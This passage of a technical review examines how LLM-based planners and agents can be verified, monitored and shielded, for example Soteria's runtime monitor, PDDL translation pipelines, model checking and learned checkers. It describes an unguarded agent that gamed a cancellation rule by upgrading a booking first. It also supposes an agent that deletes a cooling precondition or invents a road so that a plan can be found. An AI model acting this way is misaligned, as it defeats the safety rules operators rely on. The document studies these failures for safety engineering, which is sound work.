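People first have to supply the rules, which they do by correcting a draft that a language model writes from policy documents. This took a few hours for each benchmark. A tool contract states what must hold before and after a single tool call. A policy rule covers a sequence of calls, for example "before cancelling a reservation, check that none of its flights has been flown".

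The language model then writes its plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes are stages and whose arrows are actions, some of which have a guard, a condition that must be true before the plan can follow that arrow. A reactor plan in this form might look like this:

| Stage | Guard | Action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | fill | Filled |
| Filled | none | cool | Cooled |
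| Cooled | none | read thermometer | Measured |
| Measured | below 60°C | add-catalyst | Reacted |
| Measured | 60°C or above | none | Stopped |
| Reacted | none | drain | Finished |

Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program verifier, which tries to prove three properties for every result that the tools might return:

- **Tool contracts.** Each action's precondition must follow from what the plan has established by then. If the "below 60°C" guard were missing, Dafny could not prove that the contents are cool when the catalyst goes in, and it would reject the plan.
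- **Progress.** Every stage must be reachable, and at every stage at least one guard must be true. If the second guard were "above 60°C", a reading of exactly 60 would leave the plan stuck with a full tank.
- **Policy compliance.** Every path to an end stage must obey every policy rule. To check this, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls, their order and their results.

If a proof fails, the language model receives the reason and repairs the plan, with up to eight retries. In the paper's example, a draft plan looked up a reservation and cancelled it if the customer had booked it within the past 24 hours. Dafny rejected the draft because it never checked whether the customer had already flown. Soteria does not accept plans with loops, so a step such as "cool until the reading is below 60°C" would have to be written without one.

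A language model also carries out the plan and may depart from it, so Soteria has a runtime monitor. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, checks the rules that apply to it, and blocks it if it would break a rule. The agent then sees which steps the plan still allows.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks (50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 with files and documents) using four language models. Soteria broke no rule in any of them. The four alternatives, one of which had no safeguards, kept to the rules in at most 93 per cent of the tasks in any benchmark. Soteria also completed more tasks within the rules. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four language models, the results were:

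| Tasks completed without breaking a rule | Soteria | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 88.0% | 56.0% |
| Shop | 90.4% | 46.5% |
| Files and documents | 18.6% | 11.6% |

Soteria's margin is less certain for weaker models. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4 mini and only three retries, Soteria completed 50.8 per cent of tasks within the rules, compared with 48.0 per cent for the best alternative, a difference that chance could explain.

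### What the proof and the monitor each contributed

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time. The sub-plans in the third row below are standard procedures that Dafny has already verified and that a plan can call as a single step.

| Airline tasks with no rule broken | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
| With verification | 80% | 56% |
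| With verification and sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| With verification, sub-plans and monitor | 100% | 100% |

Verification alone raised compliance by only 6 and 2 percentage points, because a proof about a plan no longer applies when the agent departs from it. Most of the safety improvement came from the monitor. The plan mainly helped the agent finish its tasks. In the shop tasks, Opus without a plan often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human.

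The 100 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The monitor enforces the same 98 rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so a correctly programmed monitor was bound to score almost perfectly. The result cannot show that the rules are right. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

One example shows how a rule can miss its purpose. A customer wanted to cancel a booking that did not qualify for cancellation. The agent, running without safeguards, upgraded the booking to business class, which does qualify, and then cancelled it. The agent received full marks on the benchmark. Soteria would have made the agent first check whether any of the flights had already been flown, but none of its rules on changes and cancellations forbids upgrading a booking to cancel it.

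The rules also require an earlier check without limiting how old it can be. A temperature reading from an hour ago would satisfy a reactor rule of the same form, "before adding catalyst, obtain a temperature reading below 60°C", although the tank might have warmed up since.

### When verification does not finish

Sometimes the language model uses up its retries, or Dafny finds no proof within its limit of ten seconds per stage. In a test with GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 planning rounds with sub-plans ended in a verified plan, compared with only 38 of 60 without them.

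In the remaining cases Soteria runs the best partly verified plan. It warns the agent about the rules that Dafny could not prove, and the monitor continues to check every call. This is reasonable when a blocked call only costs time, but a monitor has three limits that matter for an irreversible step:

- It cannot foresee that a permitted call leads to a dead end.
- It can forbid an action but cannot make one happen. Blocking calls would not enforce "after adding catalyst, keep the cooling on".
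- Some rules depend on a call's own result, so the monitor can finish checking them only after the call has run.

For the catalyst step, an unfinished proof should therefore count as a refusal. Soteria's strict mode works this way. It runs only fully verified plans and blocks any action outside the plan, even a harmless lookup. The experiments used the looser mode. In either mode, Soteria aborts if a tool returns a result that breaks the tool's contract, because the proofs depend on that contract. Stopping is safe for an airline booking but may not be for a reactor with the catalyst already in it.

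### Translate and solve

In the second design, the language model translates a description in ordinary language into PDDL, and a sound planner produces the plan by solving the resulting problem. Every plan is then valid in the translated model, so the main risk is a mistranslation.

The LLM+P system translates each problem into PDDL once and accepts the result. *LOOP* (Virwani and Suryawanshi, 2025) instead sends the planner's feedback to the language model, which revises its PDDL. It also adds a memory of earlier problems and a panel of language-model agents that vote on each result. Virwani and Suryawanshi tested LOOP with GPT-4 on six domains, where it solved 85.8 per cent of problems, compared with 55.0 per cent for their reconstruction of LLM+P.

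| Problems solved | LOOP | One-shot translation |
|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 80% | 0% |
| Rovers | 80% | 10% |
| Satellite | 85% | 50% |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 90% |
| Grippers | 90% | 95% |
| Storage | 80% | 85% |

Nearly all the gain comes from three domains, and one-shot translation did slightly better in two others. Virwani and Suryawanshi's significance test gives p = 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and another table in the paper lists the full system at 82.1 per cent. The results suggest that feedback helps where a first translation fails badly, but they do not establish by how much.

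The paper's worked example raises a more serious doubt. It shows a 12-step plan, labelled optimal, for rearranging a tower of six blocks. The first step lifts block A off D, and the second lifts D off B while the hand is still holding A. The hand in Blocksworld can hold only one block at a time, so VAL would reject the plan at the second step. The shortest valid plan takes 20 steps. A sound planner with a correct model cannot return the 12-step plan, so either the generated model omitted the condition that the hand must be empty, or the plan did not come from the planner.

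La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, automate the whole process. One language model writes a first PDDL model, and a planner tries to solve it. The language model reads the error messages and picks an agent to revise the PDDL, such as one that repairs syntax or one that looks for missing constraints. After up to four rounds, another agent translates the plan back into ordinary language. On four sets of PlanBench problems, the benefit depended entirely on the language model:

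| Problems solved | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

Translating a problem into a formal model can also make results worse. On long one-box Sokoban corridors, using the planner raised GPT-5's score from 34 to 40 per cent but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76 to 68 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78 to 20 per cent. Ramani and colleagues found a smaller loss when GPT-5 wrote formal models for a model checker instead of judging plans directly. Its accuracy fell to 95.89 per cent, excluding the 6.87 per cent of cases with no verdict.

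La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to grade each plan by comparing it with a reference answer. When GPT-5 mini graded the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the score for one set of problems varied by as much as 12 percentage points, whereas VAL would have given the same result each time. This variation is far too small to explain GPT-5.4's gains on PlanBench, but differences of a few points elsewhere mean little.

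The final translation and the repairs both weaken the planner's guarantee in this system. A language model translates the plan after the planner has finished, so it could drop the cooling step from a valid plan, and an operator would read the faulty version. If the reactor's cooling pump is broken, the correct answer is that no plan exists. An agent that treated this answer as an error could delete "(cool)" from the model, which would let the planner find a plan, and only other language-model agents could stop it.

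Monti and colleagues set up their Sokoban tests more cautiously. People wrote and checked the domain file, and the language model wrote only the task file. After three failed attempts, the system told the user it had found no satisfactory solution. If a reactor planner were set up this way, the language model could still record a hot tank as cool, but it could not remove a precondition from add-catalyst.

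### Language models that guide a sound search

The third design keeps a human-written planning model and a conventional search, and uses a language model only to make the search faster. A search planner needs a heuristic that estimates how far each state is from the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write this heuristic as a short Python program.

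The researchers gave the language model the domain file, two example tasks and sample heuristics from other domains, and had it write 25 heuristic programs for each domain. They ran all 25 on training tasks, kept the one that solved the most, and used it for every new task in that domain. They did not use the language model after that, and never gave it the test tasks.

The search applies only actions whose preconditions hold, and it stops only at a goal. A bad estimate from the heuristic sends the search in the wrong direction and wastes time, but it cannot make the plan invalid. Nobody therefore has to prove anything about the heuristic, which would be hard.

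Heuristics generated by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test tasks. The best of six standard heuristics solved 324, even though it ran in a highly tuned C++ planner and R1's ran in a slow Python planner built for teaching. All the experiments cost about $7 in API charges.

The results in domains with dead ends were mixed:

| Tasks solved, out of 90 | DeepSeek R1's heuristic | Best standard heuristic |
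|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 70 | 30 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 43 |
| Floortile | 4 | 14 |

In Spanner, the generated program assigns a different spanner to each loose nut and adds a large penalty if the spanners run out. This steers the search away from reaching the gate with too few spanners. The programs for Sokoban and Floortile helped the search less than the standard heuristics did.

When this design fails, it usually returns no plan, as happened on 347 of the 720 tasks within the 30-minute limit. The search can also miss a plan if the heuristic marks a solvable state as unsolvable. In one domain, some plans had about 1,500 steps, while those found with a standard heuristic never exceeded 800. Longer plans give the equipment more chances to fail. The guarantee also has a small gap, because the generated program runs inside the planner and could in principle alter its data. Running a validator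 on the finished plan would close that gap.

Of the three designs so far, this is the safest way to use a language model for an irreversible step, because the language model's errors usually only waste time. But a person must supply a correct planning model, a requirement that translation is meant to avoid.

### Verifying a learned policy

A learned policy gives a validator no finished plan to check, but engineers can try to verify the neural network instead.

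*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes a way to check a network's individual decisions. An engineer writes a rule that forbids an action over a range of inputs, such as moving forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, with some allowance for sensor noise. A program translates the network and the negation of the rule into constraints, and a solver searches for an input that breaks the rule. If none exists, the network obeys the rule over the whole range. For a reactor, the check would determine whether any temperature reading from 60 to 150°C makes the network choose add-catalyst.

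Size is the main obstacle. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input, and 60 such units have more than a billion billion combinations. Solvers rule out most of these without trying them, but in the worst case solving time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Language models, with billions of parameters, are far too large for these solvers.

Checking each decision separately also does not account for what happens next. Suppose each dose of catalyst heats the tank by 10°C immediately and another 10°C a minute later, and the tank becomes dangerous at 100°C. A dose given at 85°C brings the tank to 95°C, which looks acceptable, but a minute later it reaches 105°C.

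Vinzent and colleagues (2022) check a sequence of decisions by grouping states, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) explains. In a reactor, one group might contain every state with a full tank between 50 and 70°C. The program works out which actions the network might choose in any of the group's states and which groups those actions could lead to. If no chain of groups leads from the start to an unsafe group, the policy is safe in the model.

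The grouped model includes everything the real policy can do, and sometimes more, so it can prove the policy safe but may also raise false alarms. If the network adds catalyst only below 60°C, the group from 50 to 70°C will raise an alarm because it mixes safe and unsafe temperatures. Splitting the group at 60°C removes the alarm. As the review describes the method, a person has to supply such dividing lines and needs full access to the network and a formal model of its surroundings. On planning problems with added safety conditions, the method worked in more cases than listing every state.

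For policies that choose actions at random, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates the highest and lowest probability of each action within a group of states, and follows the groups for a fixed number of steps. If the chance of a wrong catalyst order were at most 0.1 per cent at each of ten steps, the total risk over those steps would be at most 1 per cent, but the result would not cover any later steps.

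### Restricting a policy with a shield

A shield overrides the network's unsafe actions without verifying the network. To build one, a program marks the unsafe states in the model. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. While the system runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

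In the reactor example, the state "95°C with another 10°C to come" is marked because no action can stop the tank from passing 100°C. The shield therefore blocks the dose at 85°C. Soteria's monitor would look ahead like this only if someone wrote a rule for it.

The effort needed to build a shield depends on the size of the planning model, not the network, so a shield can restrict even a language model. The shield needs an accurate model, including the delayed heating, and a safe action to replace an unsafe one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a research agenda. A learned controller runs the machine while a monitor watches it, and a shield or a simpler, verified controller takes over when danger approaches. This is close to the arrangement behind Littlewood and Rushby's bound, with the learned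 controller as the complex channel.

### Checkers that are themselves learned

All these designs rely on formal rules or models that someone has to write. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training a neural network to imitate a model checker.

In RepV, a language model reads a plan and a rule in ordinary language, decides whether the plan complies, and gives a reason. A small network then predicts whether a model checker would agree. If the network predicts disagreement, RepV reverses the language model's verdict. Yang and colleagues trained the network on 400 plans that a model checker had labelled, using 15 rules that people had written both in English and in formal logic.

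RepV's verdicts matched the model checker's at least 95 per cent of the time on a driving simulator and a wheeled robot with the same commands, and at least 90 per cent of the time on a walking robot and a drone that it had not seen in training. It was more accurate than a language model alone or a plain neural classifier. But at 95 per cent accuracy, one verdict in 20 is wrong, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish between rejecting a good plan and accepting a dangerous one.

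Two terms in the paper can mislead. Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" when the language model's verdict matches the model checker's, so a plan that hits a pedestrian counts as safe if both classify it as breaking the rule. They also give each verdict a "probabilistic guarantee", 97.1 per cent in one example. This figure is an estimate from 400 further plans, and it holds only if new plans resemble those. A new robot can break that assumption, and so can an unusual situation, which is when an operator most needs the check.

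RepV is also slower than the model checker, taking about 2.5 seconds per plan compared with less than 0.1 seconds. RepV's advantage is that a user can state a new rule in English.

A learned checker also loses the benefit of Littlewood and Rushby's bound. RepV is known to be imperfect, so its probability of imperfection is 1, and the bound is no better than the planner's failure rate. RepV's error rate cannot replace that probability, because the planner and RepV both rely on language models and may fail on the same plans. *GNNVerifier* (2026) describes another learned checker, which scores the steps of a plan, the links between them and the whole plan. A planner can use these scores to decide what to revise, but they are not proofs either.

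Learned checkers may be more useful in training than as the final check. Yang and colleagues used RepV's scores to select training examples for a planner, and its plans then followed the rules 10 to 20 percentage points more often than those of planners trained in other ways. They measured the improvement with a model checker instead of RepV, so the planner had not merely learned to produce plans that RepV scores highly.

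| Design | What is neural | What is checked | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate and check | Proposing and repairing the plan | Every plan, before anyone runs it | The validator and the planning model |
| Soteria | Writing the plan and carrying it out | The plan, if the proof finishes, and every call | The rules, the tool contracts, Dafny and the monitor |
| Translate and solve | Writing the planning model, and sometimes rewording the plan | The plan, against that model | The translation and the planner |
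| Guided search | Estimating the distance to the goal | Every step, as part of the search | The planning model and the search program |
| Verified policy | Choosing each action | The network, over a stated range or number of steps | The model of the surroundings and the verifier |
| Shielded policy | Choosing each action | Each action, before it runs | The model behind the shield and the safe alternative |
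| RepV | Judging the plan, and usually writing it | Nothing, once training ends | The learned checker, and the likeness of new plans to old ones |

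## Tests of whether the formal model is right

If an engineer leaves "(cool)" out of the reactor model, even a validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness accepts the plan "fill, add-catalyst, drain". To find the mistake, someone has to state separately what the plant must never do and check the model against that rule.

### Checking a model against a safety rule

Suppose a chemist writes a rule that the tank must never be full of hot material with the product ready. The rule uses "product ready" because the model has no fact for "catalyst in the tank", and this is the closest substitute. A model checker looks for a reachable state that breaks the rule. With the precondition "(cool)" missing, it finds one after two actions, fill and add-catalyst. It reports that sequence, called a counterexample, and the engineer can see which precondition is missing.

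Smith, Holzmann and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied this method to spacecraft planners in *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (2005). They rewrote the planning model in the input language of Spin, a model checker, and used Spin to search for plans that lacked a desired property.

Shrinah and Eder describe such a case. A system had two activities that produced data, two that consumed it, and a buffer with room for four blocks. The goal was to schedule five data-producing activities. Spin found a sequence that ran both data-consuming activities first, while the buffer was empty, and then four data-producing ones. That left the buffer full with nothing to empty it, so the fifth could not run.

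### Counterexamples that no planner would return

Shrinah and Eder object that a sound planner would never return this sequence, because it does not reach the goal. They worry that an engineer might respond to such a false alarm by restricting the model until the alarm disappears, which could block useful plans or introduce new faults. A long list of false alarms could also hide a real one.

Even the correct reactor model produces a false alarm. After fill, cool, add-catalyst and drain, the plant can fill the tank again. The tank is then full and hot with the product ready, which breaks the chemist's rule even though the new load contains no catalyst. But the goal already held after drain, so a planner would have stopped there.

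Shrinah and Eder avoid false alarms by having the model checker search for a sequence that both breaks the rule and reaches the goal, and by blocking every action once the goal holds.

| Reactor model | Sequence | Breaks the rule at | Reaches the goal at | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | fill, cool, add-catalyst, drain, fill | step 5 | step 4 | no |
| "(cool)" missing | fill, add-catalyst, drain | step 2 | step 3 | yes |

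This method has been proved to report only sequences that a planner could return, and to find one whenever one exists. An engineer can also use a planner to do the search by adding breaking the rule to its goal. If a complete search finds no plan, the model is safe for the original goal.

The main example is a diver who photographs an underwater cave and uses one tank of oxygen for each swim and each photograph. The safety rule is that the diver must never be inside the cave without oxygen. With the full goal, "take the photograph and return to the surface", neither Spin nor a planner found a counterexample. With only "take the photograph" as the goal, both found a plan that leaves the diver in the cave without oxygen.

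Shrinah and Eder treat the shorter goal as improper and its counterexample as a false alarm. But a user could easily forget to write "and return", and a sound planner might then produce the counterexample as its plan. The model passed the check for only one goal, so an operator who changes the goal has to repeat the check.

The method also covers only one initial state at a time and only planners that never include unnecessary actions, which excludes a planner that fills, cools and drains the reactor once unnecessarily. Shrinah and Eder did not verify their translation from PDDL into Spin's language. A sequence that no planner would return can still happen if something else chooses the actions. For example, a language model that acts one step at a time could empty the buffer too early, so the original, unrestricted search is the safer check for such an agent.

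### A rule missing from a space planner's model

MrSPOCK, the planner for the Mars Express orbiter, shows what a separate check can find. The spacecraft needs 90 minutes of maintenance around the farthest point of some of its orbits, and successive maintenance periods must be two to five orbits apart. The planning model did not include this spacing rule, which a specialised solver was supposed to enforce while an optimiser improved the plan.

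Cesta and colleagues wrote a program that translates MrSPOCK's model and its finished plans into the input languages of two model checkers. They could then check the model for properties such as "every scientific observation is eventually followed by communication with Earth" and check each plan against the requirements.

The plan check showed that MrSPOCK could produce plans that broke the spacing rule. The cause was a bug in the optimiser, which changing some of its settings fixed. A validator that used only the planning model would have accepted the faulty plans, because the model did not include the rule.

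The automatic translation took seconds, whereas Cesta and colleagues estimate that translating a model by hand typically takes weeks or months. However, they timed the checks on plans of one to ten days, and MrSPOCK's plans cover three months. The check also worked only because the mission's staff already knew the spacing rule.

### When a language model writes the planning problem

Translate-and-solve designs have a language model write some or all of the PDDL. The usual test is whether a planner can solve the resulting problem, but a solvable problem may not match the request. If someone wants the product ready and the tank empty, and the language model writes only "product ready" as the goal, the planner will return a valid plan that leaves the tank full.

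Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Planetarium* (2024). Their benchmark pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct PDDL task files. One problem can be written in many ways, so their program compares two files as graphs rather than as text. It turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any goal facts that the others imply, and checks whether the two graphs match apart from the objects' names.

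Of the problem files written by GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, 96.1 per cent parsed and 94.4 per cent could be solved by a planner, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. Nearly three in four of the solvable files were therefore wrong, and neither a planner nor a validator would have detected the errors. The domain file was supplied and correct, so the test did not cover domain errors such as a missing precondition.

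*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for small open models, tested on 1,000 problems from 13 domains before and after training on similar problems. In a third setup, a trained model also received error messages from a validator and a planner and had up to five rounds to repair its file.

| Language model | Files that parse | Parsed files that a planner can solve | Plans that agree with the reference |
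|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 85.7% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, with feedback | 84.9% | 80.7% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.9% | 37.5% | 38.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, trained, with feedback | 79.0% | 37.6% | 38.4% |

Training helped Llama greatly, but feedback added little and gpt-oss-20b hardly improved. The last column may be unreliable. By the paper's definitions, it cannot exceed the share of all files that both parse and can be solved, which is about 69 per cent for Llama with feedback. The reported figure is higher, so Jiang and colleagues must have calculated at least one column differently. They also count two plans as agreeing if they are similar enough, so a reactor plan that omits the cooling step could count as agreeing with the correct one.

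A more basic weakness is that the feedback starts only when a file fails to parse or the planner finds no plan, so a solvable file with the wrong goal triggers no feedback. In the paper's example of a successful repair, the language model had left out a road between two places, and the planner's failure led it to add the road. If no road had existed, the same failure could have led it to invent one.

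The best available models are far larger than these and probably translate better, but using them would not make solvability a more reliable test of whether a translation is right.

### Translating the same text three times

ARc, a commercial system from Amazon Web Services, compares several translations with each other. It checks a chatbot's statements against a written policy, such as an airline's rules on refunds. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first presented the work, and a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives the results below.

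A language model first turns the policy into logical rules, which people can then inspect in structured English. To test the rules, a solver can generate cases from them, each with a known result, and a person checks whether that result makes sense. The same technique would suit the reactor. If an engineer saw the test case "tank full, contents hot, add catalyst: allowed", the missing precondition would be hard to overlook.

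When the chatbot makes a statement, three language models separately translate it into logic, and a solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. In the strictest setting, ARc approves a statement only if all three translations match and the statement follows from the rules.

| Result on one test set | One translation | Three that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Valid statements approved, out of 1,131 | 317 | 169 |
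| Other statements wrongly approved, out of 558 | 27 | 10 |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4 per cent for the strict setting. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a system that rejected everything would score 100 per cent. An operator who acts on approvals needs the last row, which shows that about one approval in 18 is still wrong. Requiring agreement made ARc approve much less often, but its approvals were only slightly more reliable.

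The figures also allow a rough test of whether the translations fail independently. With one translation, ARc wrongly approved 27 of 558 statements, or 4.8 per cent. If three translations each failed that often and independently, all three would fail together on about 0.01 per cent of statements, or less than a tenth of one statement in this test. With three translations, ARc wrongly approved ten. The three language models may not be equally accurate, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

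Part of the explanation may be that all three translations use the same policy rules. An error in those rules affects every translation, however different the translators are. Such an error is the common fault in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, and adding a fourth translator would not remove it.

### A second specification for the same request

Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, tried a more ambitious form of cross-checking on farm robots. Their system works in four steps:

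1. One language model turns a farmer's request into a mission plan.
2. Another turns the same request into a specification in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about what happens when.
3. An arbiter, which can be a person or a third language model, looks at examples of missions that the specification allows and decides whether they match the request.
4. Spin checks the plan against the specification.

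If a check fails, the system sends the error back and tries again, up to ten times per mission.

In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the plan and the specification, and GPT-5 was the arbiter. The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, with five attempts at each of 14 missions. It detected 16 conflicts and resolved ten. In one conflict, the request for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other" could mean two readings of each tree, one of each, or two taken between them. The arbiter rejected the first specification, and the system corrected it.

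An unresolved conflict between components only stops the mission. A bad plan is more dangerous when it produces no conflict. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet. The robot would have had to leave the field to finish the row, even though the language models had the field's dimensions. The results list a mission to plant 300 feet, skip a row and plant again, apparently from this farmer, as successful in all five attempts, with no conflicts.

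The plan and the specification both followed the farmer's words, which were wrong. A better translation would not have helped, because the farmer did not think to state the missing rule, "stay inside the field". The system's specifications also exclude the operator "always", the usual way to write such a rule. An "until" formula could require the robot to stay inside until the mission ends, but someone would have to ask for it. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems need constraints that apply to every mission.

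They also found that the two writers easily lost their independence. Exchanging even trivial information introduced bias, so the system compares only the number of tasks each has found. The writers are still two copies of the same language model with the same training, and both worked from the same request and background files.

The experiment did not measure how often both writers made the same mistake. Assuming that their mistakes are independent is no safer here than it was for separately written programs. A specification based on different information would be a stronger check. That information could come from a survey of the field's boundary or a laboratory test of the reactor's mixture.

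### Rules that users state and confirm

The person who wants the plan can also check the translation. In Lee, Porfirio and colleagues' *VeriPlan* (2025), GPT-4 extracts rules from a user's request, translates them into temporal logic, and then translates them back into English for the user to confirm. A model checker tests each plan against the confirmed rules. Each rule has a slider for how strict it is, and the model checker is less likely to test a rule with a lower setting.

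Twelve people tried the full VeriPlan system and versions with parts removed. They rated the full system significantly higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than a version without the step for confirming rules. Five people gave up on that version after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong and they could not correct them. The ratings measure how well the system seemed to work, and the study did not count how many plans were correct.

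One test scenario shows a risk in letting users adjust rules. A counsellor has to escort three family members to another room, one at a time, without leaving either of two quarrelling pairs alone together. Hospital safety rules require an escort. In the paper's walk-through, the first plans fail and the user lowers one rule to 50 per cent. One participant set the escort rule to 70 per cent to "negotiate".

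Neither change was necessary. The task is a version of the fox, goose and grain puzzle, which can be solved in seven trips if the counsellor brings one person back. The language model's failure to find a plan made sound rules look too strict. A complete planner would have found the solution. If the task had been impossible, it could have supplied a certificate that no plan exists before anyone relaxed a rule.

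*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, replaces the sliders with two categories. A model checker tests "hard" rules, which a plan must never break, and a language model judges "soft" preferences. Twelve general users rated the system higher with these categories than without them, and needed fewer rounds of corrections. Six professionals who tried it on their own work relied mostly on hard rules, such as those for budgets, deadlines and regulations.

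U-Define's hard rules were less reliable than their name suggests. A small language model translates them, and the paper gives its accuracy as 83.12 per cent. This figure measures how closely the text of 36 translated rules resembled versions written by the researchers, not the share of rules translated correctly. A wrong translation can still score well, because adding a single "not" sign to "if catalyst goes in, the contents are cool" barely changes the text but reverses the meaning.

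Some of the errors changed what a rule required. One rule required the cook to get a snack during cooking, but its translation allowed the snack at any time. Another language model translates each plan for the model checker, so the checker may also examine a plan slightly different from the one the user sees.

Half of the general users of U-Define were frustrated when it misread a hard rule or missed a violation. U-Define also shows plans that break hard rules, ranked by how many they break. This is convenient for planning a dinner party, but for a reactor it could rank a plan with one fatal violation above a plan with two trivial ones. The system therefore has to block any plan that breaks a rule about an irreversible step.

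### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out three components: a world model that describes the system's surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that must produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The reactor model, the chemist's rule and a model checker are a very small example of these three components.

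Critics hold that nobody can model the world well enough for such a guarantee to mean much. This extends Littlewood and Strigini's doubt about proofs to AI in general. The T2 Laboratories explosion supports the critics, because even a perfect verifier would have approved the recipe if it had relied on the owners' understanding of the chemistry.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and that it should err on the side of caution where possible. A cautious model of T2's reactor could have treated every untested temperature as dangerous, even if nobody knew about the second reaction. If the model had also included a cooling failure, the recipe would probably have been rejected until the owners ran more tests or installed backup cooling.

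This answers much of the objection, but someone still has to realise that temperature matters and that cooling can fail. A model that treats everything unknown as dangerous may also be so cautious that no plan is acceptable.

The framework also allows several world models at once, each with a probability. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure of a model in which one batch in a million explodes, and gives the other 1 per cent to a model in which an unknown reaction destroys one batch in 175. The overall risk is then about one in 17,500, almost all of it from the second model. This figure reflects the engineer's uncertainty better than one in a million does. But it depends on the 1 per cent, which is hard to justify, and a danger that nobody has imagined gets no probability.

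Another reply is that machines could learn the model and keep correcting it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a model from experience in a form a verifier can analyse, and that detect when their behaviour departs from the specification. It cites research that measures the error of learned models, but the combined system is still a proposal. Learning from mistakes is a good answer when a step can be undone, but after an irreversible step the correction may come too late.

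*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research priorities, but says they "remain challenging to construct". The difficulty depends heavily on what the model has to cover. A chemical reactor has one tank, a fixed recipe and a limited number of ways for the cooling to fail, and chemists can test the mixture in a laboratory before a planner controls the plant. There is no such limit on what the model has to cover for a robot that takes requests from strangers in a public place, so the critics' case is much stronger there.

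## Space missions: test campaigns and flight records

Members of the public cannot send requests to a spacecraft, but engineers know the ground on Mars less well than a chemist can know the contents of a tank, and nobody can go to Mars to make repairs. To assure AI planning systems, space agencies have relied mainly on long test campaigns on Earth, followed by cautious use in flight.

### Remote Agent's deadlock

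In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe built to test new technology. This was the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight. Remote Agent had a planner, an executive and a component that diagnosed faults.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes how the team tested the Remote Agent, starting with the scenarios they expected in flight and then varying them. Most of the variations ran on fast, crude simulators, where the team found between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months. The most realistic testbeds ran no faster than real time and were in heavy demand, so the team ran little more than the expected scenarios on them.

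In flight, Remote Agent met 70 per cent of its objectives in less than a day. Then its executive failed to carry out a command and stopped, although the rest of the spacecraft was working normally. Two of the executive's tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The team found the cause the same day and completed the other objectives that Friday with a new six-hour scenario.

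The deadlock came from a gap between two steps in the code. Havelund and colleagues explain the pattern with a background task that watches for changes on the spacecraft:

1. The task checks whether anything has changed since it last looked. Nothing has, so it decides to sleep until the next signal.
2. Before it falls asleep, something changes and the signal goes out.
3. The task has already made its decision, so it goes to sleep and misses the signal.

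The remedy is to combine the check and the sleep into one step that no other task can interrupt. Havelund's group had suggested this in 1997, two years before the flight, after finding the fault with the model checker Spin. They had spent about 12 person-weeks rewriting about 3,000 lines of the executive's code as a 500-line model. Spin needed at most 20 seconds for each search, and the work exposed five errors. But the model covered only part of the executive, and another part contained the same mistake.

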